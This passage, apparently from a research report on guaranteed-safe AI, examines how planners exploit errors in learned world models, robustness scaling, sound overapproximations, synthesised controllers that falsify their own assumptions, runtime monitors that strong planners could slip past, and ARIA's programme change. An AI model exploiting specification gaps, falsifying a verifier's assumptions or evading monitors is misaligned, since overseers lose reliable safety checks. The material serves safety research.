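Taken literally, the smooth-error formula gives absurd results for long plans. A plan for an hour of the human-like body's movement, specifying 48 numbers four times a second, has about 690,000 dimensions. The largest error would then be almost 1,800 times s, which is impossible for a prediction with a limited range, such as a probability, unless s is tiny. The formula's assumptions must therefore fail at some smaller dimension, and a defender of world models can object to several of them.

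One objection is that the typical error, s, may change as plans get longer. If s shrank in proportion to 1/√d, the largest error would stay constant. But if each step added an independent error, s would grow in proportion to √d and the largest error in proportion to d.

Longer plans do not have to mean larger typical errors or a much larger plan dimension, because the model's design can limit both. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) compares a model that needs up to 16 steps to predict two seconds ahead with a higher-level model that does it in one. The step-by-step model was more accurate up to one second ahead, but the higher-level model was more accurate beyond 1.5 seconds. The higher-level model also uses fewer numbers to represent each action, and planning with these actions worked better than planning with the original actions joined together. Planners can still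 exploit a higher-level model of this kind, as Schiewer's group found.

A lower average error may not help the planner. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three trained versions of LeWM on TwoRoom. The version with the most accurate one-step predictions was the worst at planning for distant goals. The versions differed in how many past observations they used, so accuracy may not be the cause of the difference in planning.

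### Whether the world divides into separate parts

The formula also treats every combination of numbers as a new source of error, but much of the world has fewer interactions than that assumes. Suppose a plan sets two numbers for each of ten machines that do not affect one another. The 20 numbers together give 10^20 cells, but a model that treats the machines separately has only 100 cells per machine, or 1,000 in all, and a tester could check every one. A trend measured on one machine would also be informative about the other nine.

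The same separation makes the planner's search easier. If σ is the typical error for one machine, the planner can find an error of about 3.0σ in each. When the score sums the results of all ten machines, these errors total about 30σ, whereas a random search through 9,000 complete plans would reach only about 14σ. Because separate parts help both testers and planners find errors, they are an advantage only if testers repair the errors before the planner finds them.

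The parts also have to stay separate under the plans a planner chooses. The planner that Lutter and colleagues used set the actions at a few points in time and filled in the rest, which gave 38 numbers for the ball and cup and 63 for the pole on a cart. The ball and cup was more exploitable despite its smaller plan space, and contact between moving bodies mattered more there than the size of the plan space. If errors cluster where parts affect each other, a planner can select plans that produce such contacts, even if they are rare in ordinary behaviour.

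Dividing a plan in time has clearer benefits. When Alrasheed and colleagues gave their planner nearby subgoals from an expert's demonstration, it succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 30% when it replanned towards the distant goal. But a planner that has to choose its own subgoals can exploit the model in choosing them too. On the AntMaze tasks whose outcome varied between runs, Liu and colleagues found that 2.3% of the top-level subgoals in failed runs lay inside a wall, compared with 0.9% in successful runs.

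### Whether data can remove the errors a planner uses

The planner exploits only a small share of the world model's errors, so developers could correct those errors by collecting data from the states the planner visits. Agrawal and colleagues tested this. They had the gradient-based planner make plans, used the simulator to compute what would really happen, and retrained the world model on the results. They also tried shifting the states and actions in the existing training data slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error, then training the model to predict the correct outcome.

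| Task | Original model | Retrained on the planner's own plans | Retrained on shifted data |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% |
| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% |

Data from the planner's own plans helped on only one of the three tasks and did not reduce the gap between predicted and true cost. The second method reduced the gap and made the score change more smoothly as actions changed. Agrawal and colleagues take this as a sign that roughness was a more important cause than missing data. In the smooth-error model, greater smoothness means fewer independent errors. If each number had only 2 distinguishable values instead of 10, the largest error in 100 dimensions would fall from 21s to 12s.

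Retraining on the planner's own data worked better for Sommer and Schilling, but they used a different kind of planner and many real attempts to grasp a cube. The two results are compatible, but they make it hard to predict whether a new system would benefit from retraining.

Developers can also start the search near the training data. *Skill-JEPA* (Couso Coddou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to turn random numbers into short action sequences like those in the training data for the current state. The planner then searches over these random numbers instead of raw actions. Success rose from 0.4% to 38% on AntMaze for goals two maze cells away, and from 42% to 62% on four other tasks for goals 80 steps away.

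Couso Coddou and colleagues also prove a limit on the error for the planner's first candidates. For a single prediction, the average error on these is at most

(average error on the training skills) + B √(D/2),

where a skill is the code for one short action sequence, B is the largest possible error and D measures the mismatch between the training skills and the planner's starting distribution. When the researchers removed the part of training that keeps D small, the gains disappeared. This suggests that the improvement came from where the planner searched rather than from a smaller plan dimension. The guarantee covers only the first candidates, and no longer applies directly once the planner starts to concentrate on those with the best scores. That later stage is where a stronger planner would differ most from a weak one.

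The smooth-error model also gives a rough idea of how much data would be enough. Suppose developers correct the million worst errors, and each correction affects only its own cell. The largest error then falls from 6.8s to 4.3s in 10 dimensions, but only from 21.5s to 20.8s in 100 dimensions, because so many other errors are almost as large. Real corrections can affect many cells, as fixing the stored positions did on Wall. Whether data can correct enough of the errors a planner could exploit in a large plan space depends on how many of them share a cause, as the errors on Wall did.

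## What a more expressive model does to exploitable error

Developers can also try to reduce a world model's errors by making it more expressive, which means able to represent a wider range of functions. A rough measure of a neural network's expressiveness is its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model of the open world would have to be very expressive, because doors, floors and people all behave differently. A critic of guaranteed-safe AI can argue that greater expressiveness makes exploitation worse, since a model that can represent more functions can be wrong in more ways.

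A more expressive model can fit its data more closely, which lowers its average error. But the data also constrain its behaviour less in regions they don't cover, where a planner may go.

### Three curves and six measurements

Suppose a plan is a single number x, the speed at which a robot crosses a room. The plan's true value is x(10 − x), which peaks at 25 for a speed of 5 and then falls because the robot starts to skid. A developer tests speeds 1 to 6 and measures values of 9, 15, 22, 25, 24 and 24, each within 1 of the true value. The developer then fits a straight line, a parabola and a fourth-degree polynomial to these measurements. For each curve, a planner picks the speed with the highest predicted value.

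| Model | Average error on the measurements | Planner limited to speeds 1–6 | Planner limited to speeds 0–8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 2.4 | Speed 6.0: predicted 27.3, true 24.0 | Speed 8.0: predicted 33.3, true 16.0 |
| Parabola | 0.7 | Speed 4.9: predicted 25.1, true 25.0 | The same |
| Fourth-degree polynomial | 0 | Speed 4.1: predicted 25.0, true 24.3 | Speed 8.0: predicted 72.0, true 16.0 |

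Within the tested range of speeds, the polynomial produces a slightly better plan than the line and a much more accurate prediction. When the planner can choose speeds above that range, the polynomial's prediction for the chosen speed is too high by 56, compared with 17 for the line.

That 56 comes entirely from small measurement errors. If the sign of each error were reversed, the polynomial would predict −40 at speed 8, and the planner would stay within the tested speeds. A plan with 50 numbers can move away from the data in many more directions than the two available to a plan with one number, and the planner needs only one direction in which the errors happen to raise the score.

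A sixth-degree polynomial can pass through all six points and take any value at speed 8. The data do not determine which value is right, so the value depends on the fitting method or, in an audited model, on the experts who write it.

Too little expressiveness also leads to bad plans. A straight-line model can't represent a best speed in the middle of the range, so the planner always chooses one end. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that world models with a compact internal state may lose information about a hazard.

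Extra parameters cannot make up for missing information. Tian and colleagues tried to recover individual movements from states that determine only their sum. Using a network with over twenty times the parameters and three times the training improved the score by at most 0.02, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Expressiveness alone does not determine how much a model overrates a plan. Liu and colleagues trained a second network to propose plans that resemble recorded behaviour and lead towards the goal. The same world model overestimated these plans by only 1.2 on average, compared with 17.4 for plans from a long search.

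### How many parameters a smooth fit needs

A theorem about neural networks contradicts the simple claim that larger models are easier to exploit. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. Let n be the number of data points, d the input dimension and p the number of parameters. They proved that if a model fits noisy data more closely than the noise level, its Lipschitz constant is at least on the order of

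√(nd/p),

leaving out logarithmic factors and a factor for how closely the model fits.

Fitting n points at all takes about n parameters. The CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images (n) of 3,072 numbers each (d), so a model that fits it with 50,000 parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of at least about 55. With 1.5 million parameters, this lower bound falls to about 10. Lowering it to 1 takes n × d parameters, or about 150 million.

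The proof weighs the chance of a lucky fit against the number of functions available:

1. Take one function with Lipschitz constant L, chosen before seeing the data. Concentration of measure makes it almost constant over random high-dimensional inputs, so it fits n random labels with a probability of at most about e^(−nd/L²).
2. With p parameters of limited size, a model can represent roughly e^p noticeably different functions.
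3. For any of them to have a reasonable chance of fitting, p must be at least about nd/L². Solving for L gives the bound.

About n × d parameters are also enough, because a model can store each data point's d coordinates and label and place a gentle bump at each point. This takes n(d + 1) numbers.

More capacity is therefore necessary for robustness here, because a small model that fits the same noisy data has to be steep somewhere. But the theorem assumes noisy data, and a testbed with a deterministic simulator may have no noise. A small, smooth model might then fit perfectly. Even when the data is noisy, developers can stop training before the model starts to fit the noise.

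The right value of d is uncertain too. It might count only the directions in which pictures vary, which number about 32 for CIFAR-10 on the higher estimates. A smooth fit would then need only 1.6 million parameters. For MNIST, Bubeck and Sellke assumed 15 to 150 directions and estimated 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments on MNIST, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet, a set of 14 million photographs, Bubeck and Sellke estimated 10 to 100 billion parameters, at a time when robustly trained networks had at most about a billion. They call these comparisons highly speculative.

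Later work changed the theorem's assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) proved a weaker bound of √(n/p) for any data in a bounded space. It also showed that if the number of data points is more than exponential in the dimension, no model, however large, can fit them all smoothly. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes an extension from squared error to the loss functions that classifiers commonly use.

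*Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) extends the theorem to conditions closer to those of world models, which learn from sequences of states and predict many numbers. If each state depends only on the one before and the overall statistics stay constant, the bound is unchanged, given enough data. If the output has K numbers, the bound can be weaker by a factor of √K, which is about 274 for the latent state in Wall. The bound does not weaken in this way if the noise is independent of the input. Each extension relaxes only one assumption, so none covers sequences and long outputs together. Peter also cites a type of model that stays fragile however many parameters it has, so meeting the bound does not guarantee robustness.

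For a planner, smoothness helps mainly near the data. If the model and the truth agree at some data point and both have a Lipschitz constant of at most L, the model's error at a distance r from that point is at most 2Lr. This bound limits a planner that can choose actions far from any in the data much less than it limits an attacker who can change a picture only slightly.

### Larger classifiers and language models

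Experiments on image classifiers show that the effect of model size on robustness depends on training. Sun and colleagues concluded in 2019 that larger networks under ordinary training withstood limited attacks better but gained no real robustness.

Adversarial training has made more progress, though with diminishing returns. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan et al., 2023) reports that the best accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 images rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. It also found that extra compute helps adversarial training less than it helps ordinary training. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer et al., 2024) varied network size and the amount and quality of the data. Its scaling laws predict that accuracy under attack will rise slowly and level off at about 90%, whereas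 accuracy on unaltered images is already close to 100%.

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) compared image models trained in many ways. The average success rate of attacks fell from nearly 50% for small models to below 15% for the largest, or by about 13 percentage points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The fitted line reaches zero at about 35 billion parameters, and a success rate can't be negative, so the trend must flatten somewhere. Most of the attacks were general disturbances, such as random changes, masks and image corruptions. A planner searches for the errors that favour it most, so resistance to general disturbances is weak evidence about exploitation.

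*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) describes earlier work on language models as leaving open whether size helps or hurts robustness. It also warns that experiments on a few model sizes with fixed computing power support only limited conclusions, because more computing power for the attack or the defence could drastically change the success rate. A study of world models that used only one planner would have the same problem, since a larger model might resist a search of 9,000 plans better than a small one and still fail against a search of a trillion.

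### Robust training for world models

Training can also make a world model more robust without making it larger. In November 2026, Rathbun and colleagues reported a defence against their own attack, which alters a robot's camera images. They retrained the encoder, which turns an image into a latent state, to give an altered image nearly the same latent state as the original.

Tests of the retrained encoder covered four families of world model, including DINO-WM and LeWM. In another, r2Dreamer, altered pictures had made the model prefer the attacker's plan in 63% to 90% of cases, depending on the task, and retraining the encoder cut this to between 7% and 15%. DINO-WM and LeWM recovered almost all of their planning success under attack. The protection was less complete in the two most complex settings, a simulated walking body and recordings of a real robot arm.

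A more expressive predictor could not have replaced the new encoder. Rathbun and colleagues proved that if an encoder gives pictures of two different states the same latent state, and some action has different results in those two states, no predictor can be right about both. In their experiments, adversarially training only the predictor added little or no robustness and noticeably lowered success on unaltered pictures.

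A planner chooses actions but doesn't change the images, so a robust encoder does not stop it from exploiting errors in the predictor. Agrawal and colleagues' adversarial training is closer to what is needed because it perturbs the actions as well, and it achieved its gains without adding parameters.

### Larger world models with the same planner

The most direct experiment would be to increase a world model's size while keeping its data and planner the same, and measure exploitation at each size. Several groups have done parts of this.

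In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained world models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on the same robot recordings. All the models used the same encoder, and the planner's settings were fixed for each robot, except that it planned further ahead on harder tasks. Prediction error fell steadily as training computation grew. A curve fitted to models of up to 2 billion parameters predicted the errors of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which were roughly 0.2, to within about 0.001.

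Average error on recorded actions therefore extrapolates well, at least over this range. The 8-billion-parameter model also did better on a real robot arm, lifting an object in 50% of attempts, compared with 30% for the 4-billion-parameter model.

The trend was much less regular on a simulated task in which the arm had to reach around a kitchen appliance. Smaller models often outperformed larger ones, and one with 300 million parameters beat one with a billion. These models were trained to predict only two steps ahead from their own predictions. When Zholus and colleagues extended this to ten steps and used sharper images, larger models once again did better, while models below 300 million parameters typically left the arm stuck on the wrong side of the obstacle. They did not compare the predicted and true scores of the chosen plans, so exploitation is only one possible cause of the failures.

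Alrasheed and colleagues enlarged a predictor 81-fold, from 3.75 million to 305.5 million parameters, and kept the planner's settings fixed. Only the first increase in size came with more data. Predictions improved, but the model still reliably ranked an expert's actions above random ones only for targets up to ten steps away. This test gives little evidence about exploitation because it used random actions, and a search finds more misleading plans than random sampling does.

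Success can also fall as a model grows. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, enlarging DINO-WM from 44 to 98 million parameters lowered success on PushT from 55% to 35% for goals 50 steps away. A two-level model with 94 million parameters reached 78%. More exploitation could explain DINO-WM's drop, but so could overfitting or planner settings that suited the smaller model better.

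*DeepJEPA* (2026) has the tightest controls. It varied how many times the network repeats its calculation for each prediction, from one to four, while keeping the trained network, the starting states, the number of candidate plans and the planner's random seeds the same. Four repetitions did not beat one on any of the five tasks. But this is not quite a test of capacity, because repetition adds computation without adding parameters.

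None of these experiments measured how much a planner exploits the model as the model's capacity grows, and no published study seems to have done so with the data and planner held fixed. The smooth fall in prediction error doesn't establish that exploitation falls too. *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance* (2026) reaches the conclusion in its title, and on TwoRoom the adversarial rate rose slightly when the model's validation error fell. Zholus and colleagues have released all their trained models, so another group could measure the adversarial rate in simulation across a 360-fold range of model sizes.

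## Whether a conservative model escapes the trend

The learned world models in these experiments give a best guess, which can be too optimistic. Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI want a model that instead predicts a range of outcomes wide enough to contain the true one. Their main reply to the testbed results is that exploitation of learned predictors does not test a model built this way.

### A bound that no planner can beat

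Such a model is called a sound overapproximation, and making it sound makes it less precise. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s, and the only braking assumption in its world model is that the brakes slow it by at least 5 m/s². The stopping distance from speed v with deceleration a is v²/(2a), so the model predicts that the car will stop within 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m. If the brakes actually slow the car by 8 m/s², it stops after 25 m, and the prediction is imprecise but correct.

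A verifier using this model lets the car travel at 20 m/s only if at least 40 m of road ahead is clear. As long as the assumption holds, no plan that passes this check can make the car hit a stationary obstacle, however many plans the planner compared.

The optimizer's curse does not apply here. Write V(p) for the true value of a plan p, and L(p) for the lowest value that the model allows. Soundness means that L(p) ≤ V(p) for every plan. That includes p*, the plan with the highest L, so

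V(p*) ≥ L(p*),

and the chosen plan is at least as good as the model guaranteed. The number of plans doesn't appear in this inequality. The planner can still miss a better plan because the model is too pessimistic about it. If p′ is the truly best plan, then

V(p′) − V(p*) ≤ V(p′) − L(p*) ≤ V(p′) − L(p′).

The first step holds because V(p*) ≥ L(p*), and the second because no plan has a higher L than p*. The planner therefore loses at most the amount by which the model underrates the best plan.

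Dalrymple and colleagues define soundness for a whole model rather than a single number. Let f be the real rule for how states change, g the model's coarser rule, and a the relation that links each real state to its coarse descriptions. The model is sound if

f # a ⪯ a # g,

where # means "do the left one, then the right one". If the real world takes a step and someone then describes the result coarsely, that description must be among those the model allows when it starts from a coarse description and takes the step itself. The car's real state includes the temperature of its tyres and the wear on its brake pads, whereas the coarse state has only position and speed.

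People are harder to model than brakes. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both highly accurate and easy to interpret. They suggest listing the possible behaviours for each person, without probabilities, and requiring the verifier to check safety for every combination of these behaviours.

### When the assumption is false

On ice, the brakes might slow the car at only 2 m/s², so it would need 100 m to stop. The proof that 40 m is enough is still mathematically valid, but it doesn't apply to this road. If the obstacle is 40 m away, the car hits it at √(20² − 2 × 2 × 40), or about 15.5 m/s.

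Planner strength matters again in this situation, because optimizing against a sound bound removes the extra margin that would have protected the car from a false assumption. A cautious driver might habitually leave 120 m and stop in time even on ice. A strong planner that minimizes travel time leaves exactly the 40 m that the verifier requires, because any more would slow the trip.

The planner also chooses where to drive. Suppose one candidate route in 1,000 takes a shortcut across a frozen lake. The model assumes good braking everywhere, so it rates the shortcut as quick and safe. A planner that compares 10 random routes has about a 1% chance of finding such a shortcut, while one that compares 10,000 is almost certain to find it and choose it. As with the error rate ε, safety depends on how likely the assumption is to hold on the chosen route rather than on an ordinary one.

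For a sound model, the question is therefore whether a plan can make the model's assumptions false, rather than how large its errors are. A car can do this by driving onto a frozen lake, or by braking for so long on a mountain road that its brakes overheat and weaken.

The Rowhammer attack is a well-known example from computer security. Proofs about software usually assume that memory keeps whatever the program wrote there. In Rowhammer, a program reads the same memory cells so many times and so fast that electrical interference changes the contents of neighbouring cells. Each read is permitted, but together they make the assumption false, and attackers have used this to extract secret keys. A defender can model the electrical behaviour too and prove that a program never produces such patterns of reads. That would stop the known attack, but the new proof would depend on assumptions about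 the electronics.

### The robot that parked in the corner

Rowhammer took human ingenuity, but automatic tools also find plans that defeat an assumption. In reactive synthesis, a designer formally specifies assumptions A about the environment and guarantees G about the system, and a tool tries to construct a controller that makes A ⇒ G true ("if A holds, then G holds"). This formula is also true whenever A is false. *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) reports that tools regularly produce controllers that satisfy the formula by making A false.

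The example is a maze of six cells, in two rows of three. Walls separate the rows on the left and right, so a robot can change rows only in the middle. The controlled robot has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners forever. The tool may assume that a second robot keeps visiting the other two corners, and therefore never blocks the middle for good.

The tool slugs found a strategy that the designers had not intended. When the second robot goes to the upper row, the controlled robot drives to the lower left corner and stays there. The second robot can then never visit that corner again, so the assumption is false and the formula is true, even though the controlled robot has stopped doing its job.

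For GR(1), the class of specifications in the example, such tools determine which states have a winning strategy, so this result does not come from weak search. A stronger planner could not search the maze more thoroughly, and would need a better specification to find the intended strategy reliably.

Majumdar and colleagues added the requirement that, after any finite sequence of moves, the second robot must still be able to fulfil its assumption. Their algorithm then found the intended strategy, in which the robots take turns in the middle. Its worst-case running time grows with the square of the problem's size, as the usual method's does.

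According to *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014), the problem cannot arise if the environment is able to fulfil the assumptions whatever the system does. An assumption about the weather meets this condition because a car can't change the weather, but an assumption that the road under the car is dry doesn't, because the car chooses the road. Developers could therefore try to rely only on assumptions that the planner cannot influence. However, they would also have to make an assumption about what a superhuman planner cannot influence.

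These remedies work in the maze because the model includes every move that could block a corner. A braking model with no variable for the road surface can't represent a move that would make its assumption about the surface false, so the algorithm can't forbid that move.

*Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) warns that developers may choose a model's assumptions because they make a controller possible rather than because they describe the real environment. It also describes an earlier method that weakens an assumption after it is violated, then looks for guarantees that are still achievable. For instance, after the car had braked at only 2 m/s² on ice, the method might assume only that much braking. The highest speed from which the car could stop within 40 m would then fall from 20 to 12.6 m/s. This helps only if the car survives the first violation.

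### How quickly predictions widen

A weaker assumption is harder to break, but it makes the model predict a wider range of outcomes. Some of that range reflects real ignorance. If a robot's model allows a person to walk at up to 2 m/s in any direction, the person could be anywhere within 2 m after one second and within 20 m after ten. In an ordinary room, the robot could not prove that any spot would still be free after ten seconds.

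The calculation itself widens the predicted set further. The exact set of reachable states often has a complicated shape, so a verifier encloses it in a simpler shape that also contains states that cannot occur. Suppose the true set is a square and the verifier stores only the lowest and highest value of each coordinate. If the square turns by 45°, the smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide. At the next 45° turn, the verifier rotates that box instead of the square, and the new box around it is twice as wide as the original square. After 20 turns, the predicted box is 1,024 times as wide as the square, although the square's size has not changed.

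Predicting K steps with a neural network means applying the network K times. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) explain that the bounds on these predictions become looser as K grows, which makes it difficult to verify more than a very short horizon. They trained controllers to be safe for one step, then two, and so on, and kept training on starting regions where the controllers had come close to failing. They also trained separate controllers for different groups of starting states.

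On five simulated driving and drone tasks, this gave verified horizons up to about ten times as long as those of earlier methods. The controllers also stayed safe in tests that ran far beyond those horizons, so the limit on the proofs came from the method of calculation.

*Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (Shen and Chou, 2026) measured the widening in larger systems by comparing the range that its method certified with the spread of 100,000 simulated runs. Simulated runs can miss extreme cases, so the true range is at least as wide as this spread.

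| System | State dimension | Time covered | Certified width ÷ simulated width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six drones with linked movements | 72 | 2 seconds | 1.37 (average over positions) |
| Arm with ten joints | 40 | 1 second | 1.75 and 1.96 (tip of the arm, two directions) |
| The same arm, starting states split into 512 parts | 40 | 1 second | 1.53 and 1.44 |

The arm has a lower state dimension and a shorter horizon than the drones, but its certified range is looser. State dimension alone is therefore a poor guide to how fast predictions widen. Shen and Chou attribute the difference partly to the structure of the system. Small errors can still compound across dimensions. If the range for each of the drones' 18 position coordinates were 1.37 times too wide, the volume of the box containing all their possible positions would be about 290 times too large.

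Longer horizons had a larger effect. For a single drone under a neural controller, Shen and Chou extended the horizon up to five times. In 42% of runs, the certified set became infinite and therefore useless for proving anything. In the remaining runs, the median certified volume at the longest horizon was 18.6 times the simulated one. Splitting the range of starting angles into smaller parts and bounding each separately cut these figures to 24% and 6.2. The certified set widened much less for a learned model that predicted in separate time steps.

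Splitting is practical when only a few coordinates matter. Halving the range of each of three angles gives 8 parts to check, but halving the range of each of the 72 numbers for the six drones would give about 5 × 10²¹. A developer has to know which coordinates to split, and in an open world they may not be sure.

### A planner that searches certified predictions

Shen and Chou also built a planner that used the certified sets. It gave each candidate plan the score

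predicted cost + C × (amount by which the certified set violates the safety constraint),

where lower is better and C sets the size of the penalty. The planner pushed a T-shaped block into position, in simulation and with a real robot, and flew a simulated drone. With this score, a plan that violates the constraint can still win if C is too small. A guaranteed-safe system would have to reject such a plan outright.

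More importantly, the guarantees hold only for the learned model. The certified set contains every state that the neural network could predict from a slightly uncertain start. If the network wrongly predicts that the block will pass through an obstacle, the set includes that false prediction. The set is a sound overapproximation of the network's predictions, but not necessarily of what can happen in the world, so a planner can still exploit the network's errors.

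Shen and Chou suggest widening the sets by a measured bound on model error. One way to get this bound is conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a margin from past errors. Its usual guarantee requires new cases to resemble the ones used to set the margin. A planner that searches for unusual actions can break that condition, which is the same problem that arises when ε is measured on ordinary movements.

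They also trained networks to keep the certified sets narrow. The networks predicted almost as well as before, and their sets were much closer to the spread of outcomes under the true dynamics. The comparison with the true dynamics is essential because a network could also narrow its sets by underestimating how quickly small disturbances grow.

### Short horizons, backups and monitors

Because long predictions widen, proponents suggest avoiding them. The system can have a strong controller for ordinary operation and a simple backup controller that brings it to a safe state. The verifier then only has to prove that the backup will still work after the next step or two.

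Suppose the car's strong controller chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, and the verifier looks two steps ahead. At a steady 20 m/s, the car covers 4 m in those two steps and then needs up to 40 m to stop, so 44 m of clear road is enough. If less road is clear, the backup brakes now. Repeating this check can keep the car safe for a whole journey without predicting more than a few seconds ahead.

This works well for a car because a stationary car is usually safe. An aircraft cannot safely stop in midair, and someone who releases a virus cannot recall it. In such cases, deciding whether a state is recoverable may require the long prediction the design was meant to avoid. A planner that looks for states wrongly marked as recoverable would also be exploiting the model.

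In the second thesis for ARIA's programme, Ammann adds runtime monitoring, which checks during operation whether observations still agree with the model. A system with a guarantee still needs a monitor because the guarantee is conditional, and the monitor checks whether the condition holds. If the car tests its brakes gently every minute and finds that they can provide only 2 m/s² of deceleration, it can slow down before it needs to stop.

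A monitor helps if it can detect the violation before serious damage occurs. If the car detects the ice only when it brakes for an obstacle 40 m away, it is too late. A strong planner might also find plans whose observable effects match the model until the harm occurs. Monitoring therefore reduces the harm from some false assumptions, but the planner's strength still matters.

### Whether anyone can build a sound model of the open world

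Critics doubt that the models proponents need can be built. One argument is that a proof about symbols doesn't establish that a system is safe in the world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for example, used formal verification on the digital logic of the system that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars. Verification could rule out design errors in the logic, but not a defective transistor or an unexpected gust of wind.

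*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) makes a similar objection to world models. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software testing tool, supports formal verification as part of a portfolio. But he argues that a proof based on a world model still requires someone to show that the model matches reality, which is partly unknown. He would rather researchers spent the time analysing the threats directly.

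Dalrymple and colleagues give several replies to the objection that the world is too complex:

- A world model can include uncertainty about itself, so the guarantee becomes weaker where the model is less reliable.
- An AI that can carry out complicated, dangerous plans reliably must be able to predict the world well, so accurate enough models must be possible.
- Every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and a world model makes those beliefs explicit.

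The second reply is incomplete. A verifier has to bound every relevant harm in advance, while an AI only needs to predict the results of its own plan and can correct its course as it goes. The AI's predictions may also come from a network that nobody can audit, so its success wouldn't give people a model at the level the proposals call for.

The third reply narrows the disagreement, since Hatfield-Dodds also wants people to examine their assumptions. The remaining dispute is whether a formal model exposes enough mistakes to justify the effort of building it.

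*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) argues that proof is the only path that guarantees safe control of artificial general intelligence, and that AI will soon make it technically feasible. It also proposes that DNA synthesis machines should make only DNA with a proof of safety. Hatfield-Dodds objects that biologists don't know what much human genetic material does, so proving that a new sequence is harmless to people would be far beyond the state of the art.

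Omohundro's side of the argument relies on a much simpler check. A biosafety board could keep a list of approved sequences, and the machine would reject all others. Proving that the machine follows the list requires no model of the human body, but it does require assumptions about the board's judgement and about whether anyone can tamper with the hardware. The check is also very conservative, because it blocks every useful new sequence until the board approves it.

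Some proponents want a less restrictive model for viruses, but a model that blocks less has to represent more biology accurately. Their version would block a sequence if any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This would also block some helpful gene therapies, which need to enter cells. Yet to exclude all harm, the model would have to cover other routes, such as someone using a gene-editing tool to insert the sequence into cells.

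Another dispute is over what success in ordinary engineering proves. Dalrymple and colleagues note that about 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Omohundro likewise sees engineers' models as evidence that people can reliably predict how physical systems behave. But those engineers wanted their bridges to stand, so the low failure rate doesn't measure how often bridges would collapse if their designers searched for ones that pass every rule and still fall down.

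Omohundro accepts that current engineering rules are not enough against powerful AI. He wants developers to specify what an adversary can do, design systems that can be proven safe, and prove them safe against every attack within that specification. This suits a superhuman planner better than a rule tested only on well-meaning engineers. Safety then depends on the planner being unable to do anything the specification assumes an adversary cannot do.

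Proponents also intend the approach only for AI systems that are too capable for today's safety methods but can't discover and exploit new physical principles by computation alone. They consider it best suited to areas that science understands well, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and poorly suited to chatbots. The limit on capability excludes a planner that defeats a model of brakes by exploiting unknown physics, but not one that drives onto a frozen lake, since that takes only ordinary physics.

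### ARIA's change of course

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme was meant to provide practical evidence on these questions. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple explained why he had stopped selecting a team for the second phase of the programme's machine-learning work. The latest four or five leading AI models had all exceeded his expectations, and he now expected many of the abilities the team would have developed to arrive soon anyway. He thought it more likely than not that he would select no team.

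Dalrymple's leading idea for demonstrating ARIA's broadened modelling and proof tools was a formally verified firewall to protect internet connections between parts of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. He gave two reasons for choosing such applications. First, AI was shortening the time available to make a difference, and results come faster in information technology. Second, AI systems were becoming able to do long, complex research and development on their own, and he wanted tools that let people oversee that work well. He also expected AI companies to train models with the tools. He argued that a proof checker is harder to cheat than a set of test cases because a proof has to cover every case. A model in training could still find gaps in the specification or the assumptions.

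ARIA explains on its programme page why the applications also moved towards cybersecurity. The programme originally aimed to show how AI could control physical systems with quantitative guarantees, as a much safer alternative to general-purpose chat access. ARIA had hoped that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but concluded that rapid progress had ruled this out. It cancelled a planned second round of funding for cyber-physical systems, which combine software with physical processes, but let the existing projects finish. Dalrymple became technical adviser, and Ammann took over as director.

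None of these reasons involves a sound model failing. But the change delays testing whether useful sound models are possible for physical systems in open surroundings, which is the test that would matter most to critics. Software is an easier case, because people designed the machine that runs it and have written down what each instruction should do.

Ammann cites a programme by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which formally verified software components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter that can carry a crew. The testers were human, so the result does not establish how the components would fare against a superhuman planner. ARIA's 2026 funding call, which closed on 1 July, had one track for building and verifying security-critical components and another for adversarial evaluation.

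## Whether stronger planners find new kinds of flaw

Developers can repair the kinds of flaw they have already seen and test for similar ones. Repairs from a testbed remain useful against a stronger planner if it only finds more exploits of familiar kinds. But past exploits are a poor guide to what the planner will do if it finds exploits with causes nobody has considered.

### A test for novelty

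A flaw class is a group of exploits that share one cause in the model. Any two exploits differ in some way, so it takes a criterion to decide when one belongs to a new class. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026), a mathematical model of attack and defence, sorts attacks into "patch regions", families of attacks that the same repair can stop. This suggests a test:

1. Record the exploits that a weaker planner finds.
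2. Write down the cause of each exploit and repair it.
3. Let the stronger planner search the repaired model.
4. Count an exploit as qualitatively new if it still works and has none of the recorded causes.

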